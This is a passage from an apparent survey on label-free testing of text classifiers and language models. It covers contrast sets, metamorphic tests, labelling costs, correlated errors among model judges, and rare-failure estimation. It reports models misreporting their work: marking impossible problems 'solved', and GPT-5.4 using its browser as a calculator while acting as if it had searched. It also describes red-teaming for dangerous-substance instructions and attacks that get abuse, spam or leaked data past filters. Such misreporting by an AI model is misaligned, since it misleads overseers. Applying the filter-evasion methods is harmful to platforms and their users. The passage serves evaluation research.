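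Checking the follow-ups before testing should help more. Faghih and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write paraphrases and then check that each one asked for the same information. They kept a pair only if a separate model also found that each version implied the other. People who reviewed about 1,250 of the surviving pairs agreed that the questions were equivalent in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset. Short factual and mathematical questions may be easier to paraphrase accurately than film reviews, whose sentiment often changes with rewording. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* counts changed predictions separately from those that pass a meaning check, which shows how many findings depend on unverified text.

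### Small edits that change the right answer

Some label-dependent tests detect the opposite failure, in which the correct answer changes but the model's doesn't. For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), Gardner, Basmova and colleagues asked experts to make small changes to existing test examples, usually to change the correct answer. A contrast set is the group of altered examples made from one original.

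In one negative film review, the experts replaced "fails miserably to create any meaningful connection" with "creates a deep connection" and changed a few other phrases, which made the correct label positive. They kept the opening, including its mention of the director's ambition and vision. A classifier that had learned to associate some of the unchanged words with bad reviews might still label the review negative.

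Such shortcuts often come from gaps in the data. In SNLI, a large set of inference problems, the entailment examples (those in which one sentence follows from another) almost never contain the words "sleeping", "tv" or "cat". A model can gain accuracy by learning not to answer "entailment" when one of these words appears. The ordinary test set has the same gap, so the shortcut raises accuracy there too. A paraphrase test may also miss the shortcut, because the model will probably give the same wrong answer to a paraphrase that keeps the word "sleeping". A contrast set can expose it by keeping the word and changing the facts around it.

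Gardner and colleagues count a model as consistent on a contrast set C(x) only if it gets every example right:

h(x′) = c(x′) for every x′ in C(x)

Contrast consistency is a demanding score and shouldn't be read as ordinary accuracy. A model that got each example right 90% of the time, independently of the others, would be consistent on only about 66% (0.9⁴) of sets of four.

They built contrast sets for ten datasets, with tasks from sentiment analysis to grammar. For many of the datasets, about a week of one person's work produced roughly 1,000 examples. Models of the time scored up to 25% lower on the contrast sets than on the original tests, even though the experts hadn't designed the changes to fool any particular model. A high score wouldn't have proved the models sound, because no contrast set covers every possible edit to an example.

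To build Adversarial NLI, a 2019 dataset of inference problems, people wrote problems and tested them on a model as they went, looking for ones it got wrong. This also depends on labels, which show when the model has failed. Gardner and colleagues avoided using a model this way because the dataset can end up full of problems that reflect that model's particular weaknesses. That is a drawback when comparing different models, but less of one when looking for failures in a single model.

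*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) describes a contrast-style test of current models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair has a valid version and a version that one changed value or assumption makes impossible. In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't pull it down, and the loads lift its left end by 3.49 mm. The valid version includes a gauge reading that matches this lift, while the impossible version has the gauge showing the end moving down by 2.84 mm. The model had to mark each problem "solved" or "cannot solve".

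GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 30 impossible problems, while Claude Sonnet 5 rejected 3. Skill at mechanics didn't guarantee that a model would notice a problem was impossible. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 of the 25 ordinary problems but rejected only 7 of the impossible ones, whereas GPT-5.5 solved 16 and rejected 28.

The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 impossible problems, but it also rejected 14 valid ones, each time saying the calculation was too hard to do by hand. Without the valid versions, its 10 rejections of impossible problems would have looked like successes.

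Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 failed to reject an impossible problem in 12 of 90 replies. In 11 of these, the model pointed out the flaw, solved a corrected version and still marked the original as solved. A person reading the reply would see the warning, but software that read only the status would miss it. Most of the 12 came from the beam problems, so they may reflect that type of problem more than these models in general.

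### Tests that expect a different answer

An expected-difference test is like a contrast set, except that it compares the model's two answers with each other instead of with labels. The tester only needs to know that the edit changes the correct answer. Knowing the language is enough when the edit adds "not" to a short review, but for the beam, someone had to calculate that the new gauge reading was impossible.

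Expected-difference tests catch some of the errors that invariance tests miss. Suppose a classifier wrongly labels a sarcastic review positive because it contains the word "wonderful". If a paraphrase keeps the word and the classifier makes the same mistake, the invariance test passes. If an edit makes the review sincerely positive, the classifier still predicts "positive", which is now correct. The expected-difference test flags the pair because the prediction should have changed.

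In a two-class task, both tests flag a pair exactly when the model gets one answer right and the other wrong. They catch different errors because a model that relies on a shortcut tends to get both answers wrong on a paraphrase pair, but only one wrong on a pair whose correct answers are opposite.

Each test still has blind spots. The table shows how three artificial classifiers would do if every edit worked as intended:

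| Classifier | Paraphrase, same answer expected | Negation, different answer expected | Added praise, score must not fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "positive" with the same score | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Correct except that it ignores "not" | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Always gives the opposite label and a reversed score | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The last classifier passes the negation test because its two wrong answers differ, just as two right answers would. The directional test catches it because the tester has specified which way the score should move, and a few labelled reviews would catch it too.

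Expected-difference tests raise false alarms when an edit leaves the correct answer unchanged. To test negation, Racharak and colleagues changed "Would it be common to find a penguin in Miami?" to ask whether it would be "not uncommon". The two questions mean roughly the same thing, so a model that correctly gave both the same answer would fail the test. In Cho and colleagues' experiment, adding a negation or replacing words with antonyms produced violations in 27% of tests, and removing keywords in 39%, compared with 18% overall. Some of these edits probably left the correct answer unchanged, though the models may also have made more mistakes on these tests.

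Logic questions avoid much of this ambiguity. For *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 families of questions, each with a base question and four reformulations. Some reformulations, such as a double negation, keep the answer the same, while a single negation turns yes into no. GPT-5.4 answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly but got all five versions right in only 86.6% of families.

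Gu and Chen used labels to score these answers, but a label-free check would have found most of the failures. GPT-5.4 made at least one error in 13.4% of the families. Its base answer was wrong in 1.1%, so in at least 12.3% the base answer was right and another answer contradicted it. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini made at least one error in 39.7% of the families, and the same calculation shows a contradiction in at least 38.6%. When a model is usually right on the original question, a label-free check misses few of the errors that appear on reworded versions.

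A model can still avoid contradicting itself by hedging. When Gu and Chen turned up GPT-5.4's reasoning effort, it wrongly answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of 250 questions about "all" and "some". Negating a question doesn't change that answer, so a model that hedged on all five versions of a question would pass every consistency check. GPT-5.4 hedged on 24 to 38 of the 50 questions in four of the versions, but on only 5 in the remaining one. Comparing its answers would therefore have exposed at least 35 of the 40 families in which it made a mistake.

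## What does labelling cost, and how many more candidates do unlabelled inputs supply?

In three studies from 2026, labels from crowd workers cost between about 8 cents and 93 cents per text. At those prices, labelling a hundred film reviews would cost about $8 to $93, and labelling a million would cost about $80,000 to $930,000. Unlabelled reviews cost almost nothing, but someone still has to check the failures found with them, so the saving depends largely on how many of those failures are false alarms.

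### What people charge for labels

The cheapest labels were for a simple question about short comments. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) paid crowd workers to decide whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. Labelling 5,000 comments cost $416, or about 8 cents each, and most comments got only one label. The six workers made about 8,150 judgements in 26 paid hours, or one every 11 or 12 seconds.

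In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026) gave workers a harder task. The workers read sentences from German restaurant reviews and labelled the sentiment towards each aspect mentioned, such as the food or the service. Three people labelled each sentence, at a combined cost of £0.41 (about 55 cents).

Discarding some labels can double the price of those that remain. For *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people labelled the word "they" as singular or plural. Crowd workers cost 41 cents per example, but the researchers kept only some of their answers, which raised the price to 93 cents per usable example. Local students cost 69 cents. Labelling 100 examples took one to two hours, or roughly 36 to 72 seconds per example.

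None of these prices applies to questions that only a specialist can answer, such as Yang and Wang's mechanics problems, and specialists are scarce. Donhauser and colleagues had one expert spend several hours correcting 1,000 sentences that already had labels, and they expect labelling a large dataset from scratch would be costly.

Developers used to need labelled data to train a model, and they could set some of it aside for testing. Terragni points out that many developers now start from a pretrained language model and add a few examples or a collection of documents. Because they no longer need a labelled training set, they usually have no labelled test set either.

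Paid labels also contain mistakes. The expert in Donhauser and colleagues' study reviewed 1,435 labels from a published dataset and changed or removed 102 (7%). Some of those labels may have been right when they were made, because the guidelines had changed since the first round of labelling. In Hakimi and colleagues' study, an independent expert disagreed with the crowd's majority on about 12% of 120 comments, and on about 4% of those where the crowd had been unanimous.

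A wrong label makes a correct answer look like a failure. This matters little when a classifier gets 10% of reviews wrong. But if it gets only one in 1,000 wrong and 4% of the labels are wrong, about 98% of the apparent failures in a labelled test are labelling errors.

### Labels from language models

Language models have made labels much cheaper. Hakimi and colleagues paid $28 to label 25,974 comments with GPT-5.2. That is about a tenth of a cent per comment, roughly one-eightieth of what they paid people.

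The price of a label depends heavily on the model. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026), it ranges from $0.00002 per prediction for a model called Jev to $0.28 for GPT-5.4 Pro. Donhauser and colleagues estimate that labelling a sentence costs a quarter of a cent with a model run on the user's own hardware and about 36 cents with GPT-5.2 Pro, which is about two-thirds of what they paid three people.

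Cheap labels can be good enough for training. Hakimi and colleagues trained small classifiers on about 25,000 comments labelled by GPT-5.2. These classifiers did better than ones trained on 3,800 human labels, at roughly a tenth of the cost.

But GPT-5.2's labels depended on how the researchers asked the question. It classified 21.8% of the comments as hostile when they asked first whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration and then whether it portrayed them negatively, and 30.2% of the same comments when they asked a single question. A large training set can make up for some wrong labels, but in a test every wrong label either raises a false alarm or hides a failure.

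A language model's label counts as ground truth only if someone has shown that the model is reliable on the task. Without that evidence, checking a film-review classifier against GPT-5.2 is a form of differential testing, and it misses any mistake that both models make.

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used each of several models to judge the others' answers and compared the judgements with the true labels. Each judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one. The effect was largest for models from the judge's own provider or family.

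Adding more judges helps less than it appears to. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two of their ten judges. If every pair had that correlation, the standard formula for averaging correlated measurements would give:

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

So averaging the verdicts of ten such judges would be about as reliable as averaging those of three or four independent judges. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another until they accounted for the shared errors.

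A different kind of judge may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares ordinary language models with Jev, one of a cheaper class of specialised decision-making models. The language models also made nearly all of the errors that Jev made confidently.

Running the same model repeatedly gives even less protection. Donhauser and colleagues had the open model Gemma 3 label each sentence five times. On the simpler version of their task, its labels matched one another with an F1 score of 97%, compared with 87% for two human experts. Yet all four classifiers they tested did slightly better when trained on expert labels than on Gemma's.

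Language models have therefore removed most of the cost of labelling in bulk, but a tester still needs some human labels to find out how far to trust the models' labels. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes that judges share. At the crowd prices above, 300 labels would cost between $25 and $280.

### Where unlabelled inputs come from

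A tester can collect real text, edit it, or generate new text. Text from the web is the easiest to find, though much of it is irrelevant to any one test. Hakimi and colleagues downloaded 467,660 comments from the TikTok accounts of German political parties. They removed duplicates, comments without usable text and comments in other languages, which left 277,902. They then used a language model to select the 25,974 about immigration, or about one in 18 of the original comments.

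A product's logs record what its users type. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI used ChatGPT conversations to test models before release. OpenAI took a real conversation up to one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, then checked the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool, so nobody had to write a correct reply.

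Real conversations also make it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave differently. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it marked as tests at least 98.9% of those from ordinary test suites but only 5.38% of real conversations.

When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the simulations had predicted the right direction 84% of the time, but some of the predicted rates were far off. For example, GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, a behaviour called "calculator hacking". The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real product.

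Most testers have no access to ChatGPT's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The rates predicted from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private logs. Old public conversations are a usable substitute for private logs when looking for common failures in a chatbot, though WildChat came from earlier ChatGPT models and may suit other companies' models less well.

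A tester who doesn't have enough real text can fill in templates, as in CheckList, or edit the texts they have. Cho and colleagues turned 4,000 source inputs into 178,180 different tests, or about 45 per input.

Language models can also write the inputs from scratch. In early work on automated red-teaming, Perez and colleagues (2022) had one language model write questions meant to make another misbehave. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used the same strategy on a larger scale. They told a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write questions that might draw out instructions for making each of 19 dangerous substances, and sampled 100,000 questions per substance. Williams and colleagues went back to real conversations because questions chosen to cause trouble give a poor estimate of how often trouble occurs in ordinary use.

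### Text written to fit a chosen class

A generator can also be given a class first and write new text to fit it, so that the chosen class takes the place of a label. Ren, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models*, trained a network to write film reviews of a chosen class that a target classifier would misclassify. For example, the attack counts as a success if the network is set to generate a negative review and the target classifies it as positive.

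The generator turns a list of random numbers and a class into a review. It is trained to reproduce real reviews, fool the target, and write reviews that resemble real ones of the chosen class. For the third goal, Ren and colleagues trained a separate network for each class, called a discriminator, to tell real reviews from generated ones. The attack is label-dependent because all of this training used labelled reviews. After training, the generator needs no more reviews or labels and doesn't query the target.

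Reviews from a generator trained on short Rotten Tomatoes reviews fooled the target 90.2% of the time, and reviews from one trained on IMDB fooled it 93.9% of the time. Ren and colleagues read 100 reviews from each generator and judged 75% of the Rotten Tomatoes set and 73% of the IMDB set valid.

The chosen class is a much weaker guarantee of a review's true sentiment than a label is. When Ren and colleagues removed the discriminators, the success rates rose slightly, to 94.1% and 94.3%, but only 15% and 12% of the reviews were valid. Anyone who looked only at the success rates would have thought the attack had improved. The easiest way to get a supposedly positive review classified as negative is to add words such as "bad", but then the classifier is right to call it negative.

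When Ren and colleagues used the generator to alter existing reviews, it took 0.014 seconds per review, compared with 0.05 for TextBugger. The generator would therefore take about four hours to alter a million reviews, while a person who needed ten seconds to check each one would take about 2,800 hours.

### Why rare failures need many inputs

If a model fails on a share p of inputs, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n independent tests is:

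1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a classifier fails on one review in 10,000:

| Reviews tested | Expected failures | Chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63.2% |
| 30,000 | 3 | 95.0% |
| 100,000 | 10 | over 99.9% |

Finding no failures in a test therefore gives little information about rare ones. As a rule of thumb, if n tests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the classifier could be failing on three reviews in every 1,000, which is 30 times the rate in the table.

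Widely used models handle so many requests that even very rare failures will occur. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have only a 9.5% chance of including it.

These figures count a failure as seen only if something flags it. Labelling 100,000 reviews for a test would cost $50,000 at 50 cents each. A label-free test can cover the same reviews without that expense, but it detects only failures that break a relation it checks.

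### Forecasting failures from smaller samples

Some recent methods estimate how often a rare failure happens without waiting for it. They work on models that choose their words partly at random, and so can usually answer a question safely but occasionally give a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to several models. Llama 3.1 8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

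To avoid sampling 10,000 answers every time, they use importance sampling. They draw answers from a modified model that fails more often, then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the modified one. Suppose 50 of the modified model's 500 answers are harmful, and each of those 50 was 1,000 times as likely under the modified model as under the original. Each then counts as a thousandth of a failure, which gives 0.05 failures in 500 answers, or one in 10,000.

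The method matched the results of ordinary sampling using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. But it requires access to the model's internals and a second model to judge which answers are harmful. Angell and colleagues also found that ordinary rewordings of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording may not hold for another.

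Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model instead of the modified one, and repeatedly shift sampling towards the partly written answers that look most likely to end in a failure. Their method also uses signals from inside the model.

Jones and colleagues address a different problem, which is how bad the worst question will be among many that nobody has tried yet. For each question in a small sample, they measure the probability p that it produces the unwanted behaviour. In most of their experiments they calculated p from the probabilities the model gives to each word of a particular harmful answer, so they could measure it even when the behaviour never appeared. They then assume that for the riskiest of n questions:

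−log p ≈ A · n⁻ˢ

They fit the constants A and s to the ten riskiest questions in the sample. Under this formula, each tenfold increase in the number of questions shrinks the exponent of p by the same factor. For example, if the riskiest of 100 questions has p = 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. For 10,000 questions it shrinks by another third to −2.67, a probability of about one in 460. For 100,000 questions it is −1.78, or about one in 60.

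Jones and colleagues used a sample of 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of sample sizes, the average error was a factor of about 50, and 34% of forecasts were too low. The method also assumes that future questions will resemble those in the sample.

None of these methods applies directly to a film-review classifier that always gives the same answer to the same review. Its rare failures depend entirely on the input, so the tester has to try more reviews to find them.

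### What it costs to find one failure

Suppose each human judgement costs $0.50, within the range of crowd prices above. If a classifier gets 10% of reviews wrong, finding one failure takes ten labels on average and costs $5. If a tester instead reviews only the violations of a metamorphic relation, and 62% of them are real, as in Cho and colleagues' manual check, each failure costs $0.50 / 0.62, or about $0.81.

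False alarms matter more when failures are rare. Suppose the classifier gets 0.1% of reviews wrong, and a relation produces real violations in 0.1% of tests and false alarms in 5%. In 10,000 tests, the tester spends $255 to check 510 violations and finds ten failures.

| | Common failures | Rare failures |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's error rate | 10% | 0.1% |
| Share of violations that are real | 62% | 2% |
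| Cost per failure, labelling everything | $5 | $500 |
| Cost per failure, reviewing only violations | $0.81 | about $25 |

So even when 98% of the violations are false alarms, reviewing them costs about a twentieth as much as labelling everything. Reviewing violations is cheaper whenever the share of violations that are real exceeds the classifier's error rate.

That condition can fail if the classifier usually makes the same mistake on a review and its paraphrase. Suppose it gets 10% of reviews wrong, but real violations are only 0.1% of tests and false alarms are still 5%. Reviewing violations then costs about $25 per failure, compared with $5 per failure for labelling everything.

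The example also assumes that checking a violation takes as long as labelling a review, but the checker has to read two texts and decide whether they mean the same thing. If that takes twice as long, the costs rise to $1.61 and about $51, still well below the cost of labelling.

The calculation also assumes that the failures are equally useful. Labelling finds both consistent and inconsistent errors, while a thousand violations may all come from one weakness, such as a single misread word. The calculation ignores computing costs and assumes that the labels are correct.

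The table leaves out one advantage of labels: a tester can reuse them. If the tester runs the same labelled test on seven classifiers with 10% error rates, the cost per failure drops from $5 to about $0.71, less than the $0.81 for reviewing violations. Part of the work of reviewing violations is reusable too, since a paraphrase that preserves the original's meaning doesn't need to be checked again for the next classifier.

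### Limits on an unlimited supply

A large set of test inputs may contain little variety. If a tester writes 100 paraphrases of each of 1,000 reviews, the resulting 100,000 tests aren't independent. Suppose a failure affects one original review in 10,000 and depends on something that every paraphrase keeps, such as the kind of film. The chance that the set includes an affected review is still only 9.5%, the same as for the 1,000 originals. Even if it does include one, a paraphrase test would probably miss the failure.

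Generated text has a similar problem. Ren and colleagues generated a million reviews and counted a review as unique if more than 20% of its four-word sequences were missing from every other generated review it was compared with. Just over 70% passed this fairly lenient test.

Some generated inputs are also unlike anything a user would write. A failure on one of them may be real, but it is weak evidence of how often users will see failures. Logs, by contrast, contain only what people did with earlier products. Williams and colleagues warn that old conversations may not reveal failures that arise from a new model's abilities.

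Computing costs can also matter. Cho and colleagues sampled only 1,000 inputs per dataset because of the cost of running the models, although one dataset had 570,000. At the prices in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation*, running 100,000 pairs of inputs would cost about $4 on the cheapest model and $56,000 on the most expensive, which is more than the $50,000 needed to pay people to label 100,000 reviews at 50 cents each.

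When a model is cheap to run, the main limit is the time people have to review the results. Cho and colleagues found about 99,000 violations and checked fewer than 1,000 by hand. At a minute each, checking them all would have taken about 1,650 hours. Reviewing rules instead of single cases, as in Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment, reduces this work considerably because each accepted rule can apply to many sentences.

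## Does a malicious attacker need labelled data?

A malicious attacker usually doesn't need labelled data. A spammer already knows that their own message is spam, so they have its ground-truth label without any extra work. Getting labels starts to take work when the attacker has to train a model or build one attack that works on many inputs, but even then they can often avoid that work.

### What an attacker knows that a tester doesn't

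A spammer doesn't need labelled data, because they wrote the message and know it is spam. They only need to get it past the filter. If the filter passes the original, they have no reason to change it. If the filter rejects it, any altered version that gets through is a new mistake, provided it still makes the same offer, which the spammer can also judge. A tester who wants to find out how often a model fails, and on which inputs, needs the right answers to many inputs or some stand-in for them. Without these, the tester can see that altering an input changed the model's answer, but not which of the two answers is wrong.

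*Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) points out that attackers and testers also have different access to the model. Someone trying to get abuse past a moderation system sees only whether the system accepts each post, so they are limited to hard-label attacks. Someone testing their own model can see its parameters. Many published attacks on text assume the attacker sees the model's probabilities but not its parameters, which fits neither situation well.

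An attacker can't always keep trying inputs until one works, because a service can block an account that sends too many queries. The attacker can instead do most of the searching on a substitute model that behaves enough like the target for the same inputs to fool both.

### Letting the target label the data

A substitute model needs labelled training data, but the target can provide the labels. The attacker sends the target unlabelled texts, records its predictions and trains the substitute on them. The attacker then searches for adversarial examples on the substitute, using its gradients and as many queries as needed, and sends only the finished examples to the target.

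Training a substitute on the target's answers uses no ground-truth labels. Correct labels might even make the substitute worse, because it is meant to copy the target, including its mistakes. If a filter wrongly rejects every message containing the word "pharmacy", a substitute trained on the filter's answers can learn to do the same, while one trained on correct labels probably won't.

The attacker still has to query the target to collect its answers, and many of the adversarial examples may not transfer, as with Kurakin and colleagues' iterated attacks on photographs. An attacker who can't query the target has to get the training labels from somewhere else.

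### Labels from clusters

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *No Query, No Access, Yet Dangerous*, replace the labels with clusters. Their attack, VDBA, starts with only the texts that the attacker wants to alter. A public language model turns each text into a list of numbers, and a standard clustering method uses these lists to sort the texts into two groups. Each text's group becomes its label, and a substitute model learns to tell the groups apart. VDBA then splits each group again to train more substitutes and runs five existing attacks against all of them. It picks the altered text that best combines a large drop in a substitute's confidence with a high similarity to the original.

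The reasoning is that an edit that moves a picture of a corgi out of the broad class "dog" should also move it out of "corgi". For film reviews, though, the two groups need not be positive and negative. They could just as well be long and short reviews, or reviews of comedies and reviews of thrillers.

Wang and colleagues tested VDBA mainly on two datasets. SST5 has 2,210 test sentences from film reviews in five classes, from "very negative" to "very positive", and Emotion has 2,000 Twitter messages in six classes. On the two smaller models, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, they compared VDBA with eight other attacks, which could use the target's gradients and probabilities but were limited to about 35 queries per text. On the language models, they compared it only with CT-GAT, a text generator trained on earlier adversarial examples.

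| Target | SST5, VDBA | SST5, best rival | Emotion, VDBA | Emotion, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 52.08% | 46.11% | 43.15% | 40.58% |
| RoBERTa | 45.03% | 41.50% | 42.05% | 37.65% |
| Qwen2 | 45.99% | 27.36% | 36.35% | 24.20% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36.91% | 19.85% | 29.30% | 17.85% |
| GPT-4o | 35.37% | 20.23% | 27.65% | 16.15% |

The attack's success rate is 52.08%, about 6 percentage points higher than that of earlier attacks, but the abstract gives 52.08% as the improvement. The earlier attacks would do better without the query limit. The three language models date from 2024, so the results may not hold for current ones.

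These rates are also a poor guide to how many mistakes the attack caused. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful whenever the target's answer changes, even if it moves from "negative" to "very negative" or from wrong to right. They don't report how accurate the targets were on the unaltered texts. When they trained RoBERTa on a dataset with 28 emotions and attacked it with the same film-review sentences, its answer changed 85.68% of the time. Even a version trained to sort questions by type, which has nothing to do with sentiment, changed its answer 19.37% of the time.

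The substitute models may matter less than VDBA's design suggests. VDBA changed DistilBERT's answer on 45.27% of SST5 sentences with only five texts to learn from. A model can't learn much about sentiment from five unlabelled sentences, so much of the success probably comes from the edits, which could change the answer of any classifier that has to choose between five similar options. Wang and colleagues used a similarity score to check that the edits kept the meaning, but Morris's antonym tests showed that such scores can miss a reversed meaning.

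VDBA doesn't use ground-truth labels, the target's training data or, during the attack, the target's outputs. But Wang and colleagues chose the number of clusters, rounds of splitting and attack methods by measuring success against the same targets, which an attacker with no access to them couldn't do. Using four rounds instead of three raised success against DistilBERT on SST5 from 52.08% to 64.49%, but lowered similarity somewhat.

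### Q-faker and borrowed labels

*Q-FAKER* (Na, Choi and Lee, 2025) also sends the target no queries, but it uses ground-truth labels. It trains its substitute on a different labelled dataset for the same task. For example, to attack a spam filter trained on one collection of emails, it uses labelled emails from another. Public datasets exist for common tasks such as spam detection, so the attacker may get these labels for free. For an unusual task, someone would have to produce them.

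The substitute is GPT-2, an early language model, with one small extra layer that learns the task. Q-faker keeps the first half of a message and uses GPT-2 to generate a new second half, using the substitute's gradients to steer the text towards a wrong classification. Q-faker makes one attempt per message.

Against BERT, Q-faker succeeded on 54.6% and 43.3% of texts in two datasets for detecting sensitive company information, but on only 5.1% and 0.7% in two spam datasets. CT-GAT, the best of the rival attacks on these four datasets, succeeded on 4.1%, 10.0%, 1.1% and 0.2%, in the same order. The rival attacks could make at most ten queries per text, which is a severe limit. On the first sensitive-information dataset, a simple attack that Chen and colleagues tested against BERT succeeded 84.5% of the time, using 21 queries on average.

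Q-faker succeeded on 42.5% to 43.9% of toxic posts against LLaMA-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma2-9B, but on only 8.8% against DeepSeek-7B. All four models are small by current standards.

Rewriting half of a message can remove the part the attacker wanted to send. In one of Na and colleagues' examples, the original sentence placed two people in Enron's "office of the chairman", but the rewritten one said only that they belonged to the same Enron group. If the office was the sensitive detail, a filter would be right to let the new version through.

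Four people checked a sample of the altered texts. They correctly labelled 82% of those about sensitive information, compared with 84% of the originals, and 94% of the emails, compared with 97% of the originals. However, they rated how well the altered texts kept their meaning at only about 3.8 out of 5. That may be good enough for a tester who only needs the label to fit, but someone leaking a particular fact needs that fact to stay in the message.

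### Trigger phrases that work on many inputs

An attacker can look for a universal trigger, a short phrase that pushes the model towards a chosen answer when placed in front of almost any input. The attacker then doesn't have to work out a separate change for each message. Earlier methods needed hundreds or thousands of labelled examples to find a trigger. Two papers from 2021 introduced methods that need little or none of that data.

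In *MINIMAL*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) generate their examples from the model itself. They start with a meaningless string, "the the the", and keep replacing words until the model assigns the text to a given class with high confidence. For positive film reviews, this produces strings of words such as "captivating", "artistry" and "passion". They use these strings in place of real reviews and search for a trigger that changes the model's prediction on them.

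One three-word trigger found without real data cut a film-review classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 93.6% to 9.6%, the same drop as a trigger found with real data. It also cut the accuracy of a second classifier, which wasn't used in the search, from 86.2% to 32%.

The trigger was "useless endurance useless", even though Singla and colleagues had tried to exclude words that express sentiment. The word "useless" may well make a review sound negative to a person too, so some of the changed answers may be reasonable. The search needs no labels or real text, but it needs gradients from inside the model. An outsider would have to run it on a substitute model and hope that the trigger also works on the target.

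In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts*, Li, Liu and colleagues use a single real example. To push reviews towards "negative", they need one review that isn't negative. They make ten slightly different copies of it inside the network and combine the gradients, because the gradient from one example can be unreliable. They suggest that an attacker could write the example by hand and would then know its label, but in their experiments they took it from the test data.

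Their triggers worked on up to 100% of inputs for models built on older word embeddings, which give a word the same numbers wherever it appears. With embeddings from BERT, which depend on the surrounding words, they never worked on more than 25%. On film reviews, 16 of the 21 trigger words were also found by a search that used many labelled examples. Li and colleagues link many of the triggers to words that occur mostly in one class of the training data, which would explain why so little data is enough to find them.

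An attack can also run without queries if it has made a great many beforehand. *Query-Efficient Textual Adversarial Example Generation for Black-Box Attacks* (Yu, Chen and He, 2024) describes ABPfree, which replaces words using a precomputed table of effective swaps. It succeeded against BERT on 98.7% of long IMDB reviews and on 63.0% and 68.3% of the texts in two datasets of short texts.

To build the table, Yu and colleagues ran an ordinary attack on up to 10,000 labelled training texts and recorded which swaps worked. That attack used an average of 4,681 queries per IMDB review against BERT, so building the IMDB table would have taken roughly 47 million queries. When they used a table built on one model to attack another, the success rate on one of the sets of short reviews was between 44.7% and 57.5%.

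| Attack | Ground-truth labels | Real text | Access to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute trained on the target's answers | None | Unlabelled texts | Queries to collect the answers |
| VDBA | None | The texts to alter, or similar ones | None during the attack, but its designers tuned it on the targets |
| Q-faker | A labelled dataset for the same task | Yes | None |
| Trigger from generated strings | None | None | Gradients, unless it transfers from a substitute |
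| Trigger from one example | One | One text | Gradients, unless it transfers from a substitute |
| ABPfree | Up to 10,000 | Yes | None during the attack, but many earlier queries to the target or another model |

### Do real attackers bother with any of this?

Chen and colleagues argue that most research on text attacks has little to do with real attackers. Someone posting abuse doesn't need to hide the edits, as long as the post gets through and readers understand it. The poster probably has no training in machine learning, and an attack that takes hundreds of queries is impractical for them.

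To test the argument, Chen and colleagues built ROCKET, an attack based on six simple rules. Five make small changes to the spelling or spacing of words, and the sixth adds distracting words. They compared it with five research attacks on ten datasets. Every attack targeted BERT and had access only to its final decisions. The table shows the results for one dataset of abusive tweets, and human ratings of how well each attack preserved the harmful meaning of toxic posts.

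| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Meaning kept, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROCKET | 72.4% | 19 | 1.98 |
| DeepWordBug, stronger setting | 85.4% | 22 | 1.03 |
| SememePSO | 66.9% | 233 | 0.69 |
| BERT-Attack | 56.8% | 139 | 0.35 |
| TextFooler | 10.4% | 78 | 0.87 |
| PWWS | 9.9% | 107 | 0.94 |

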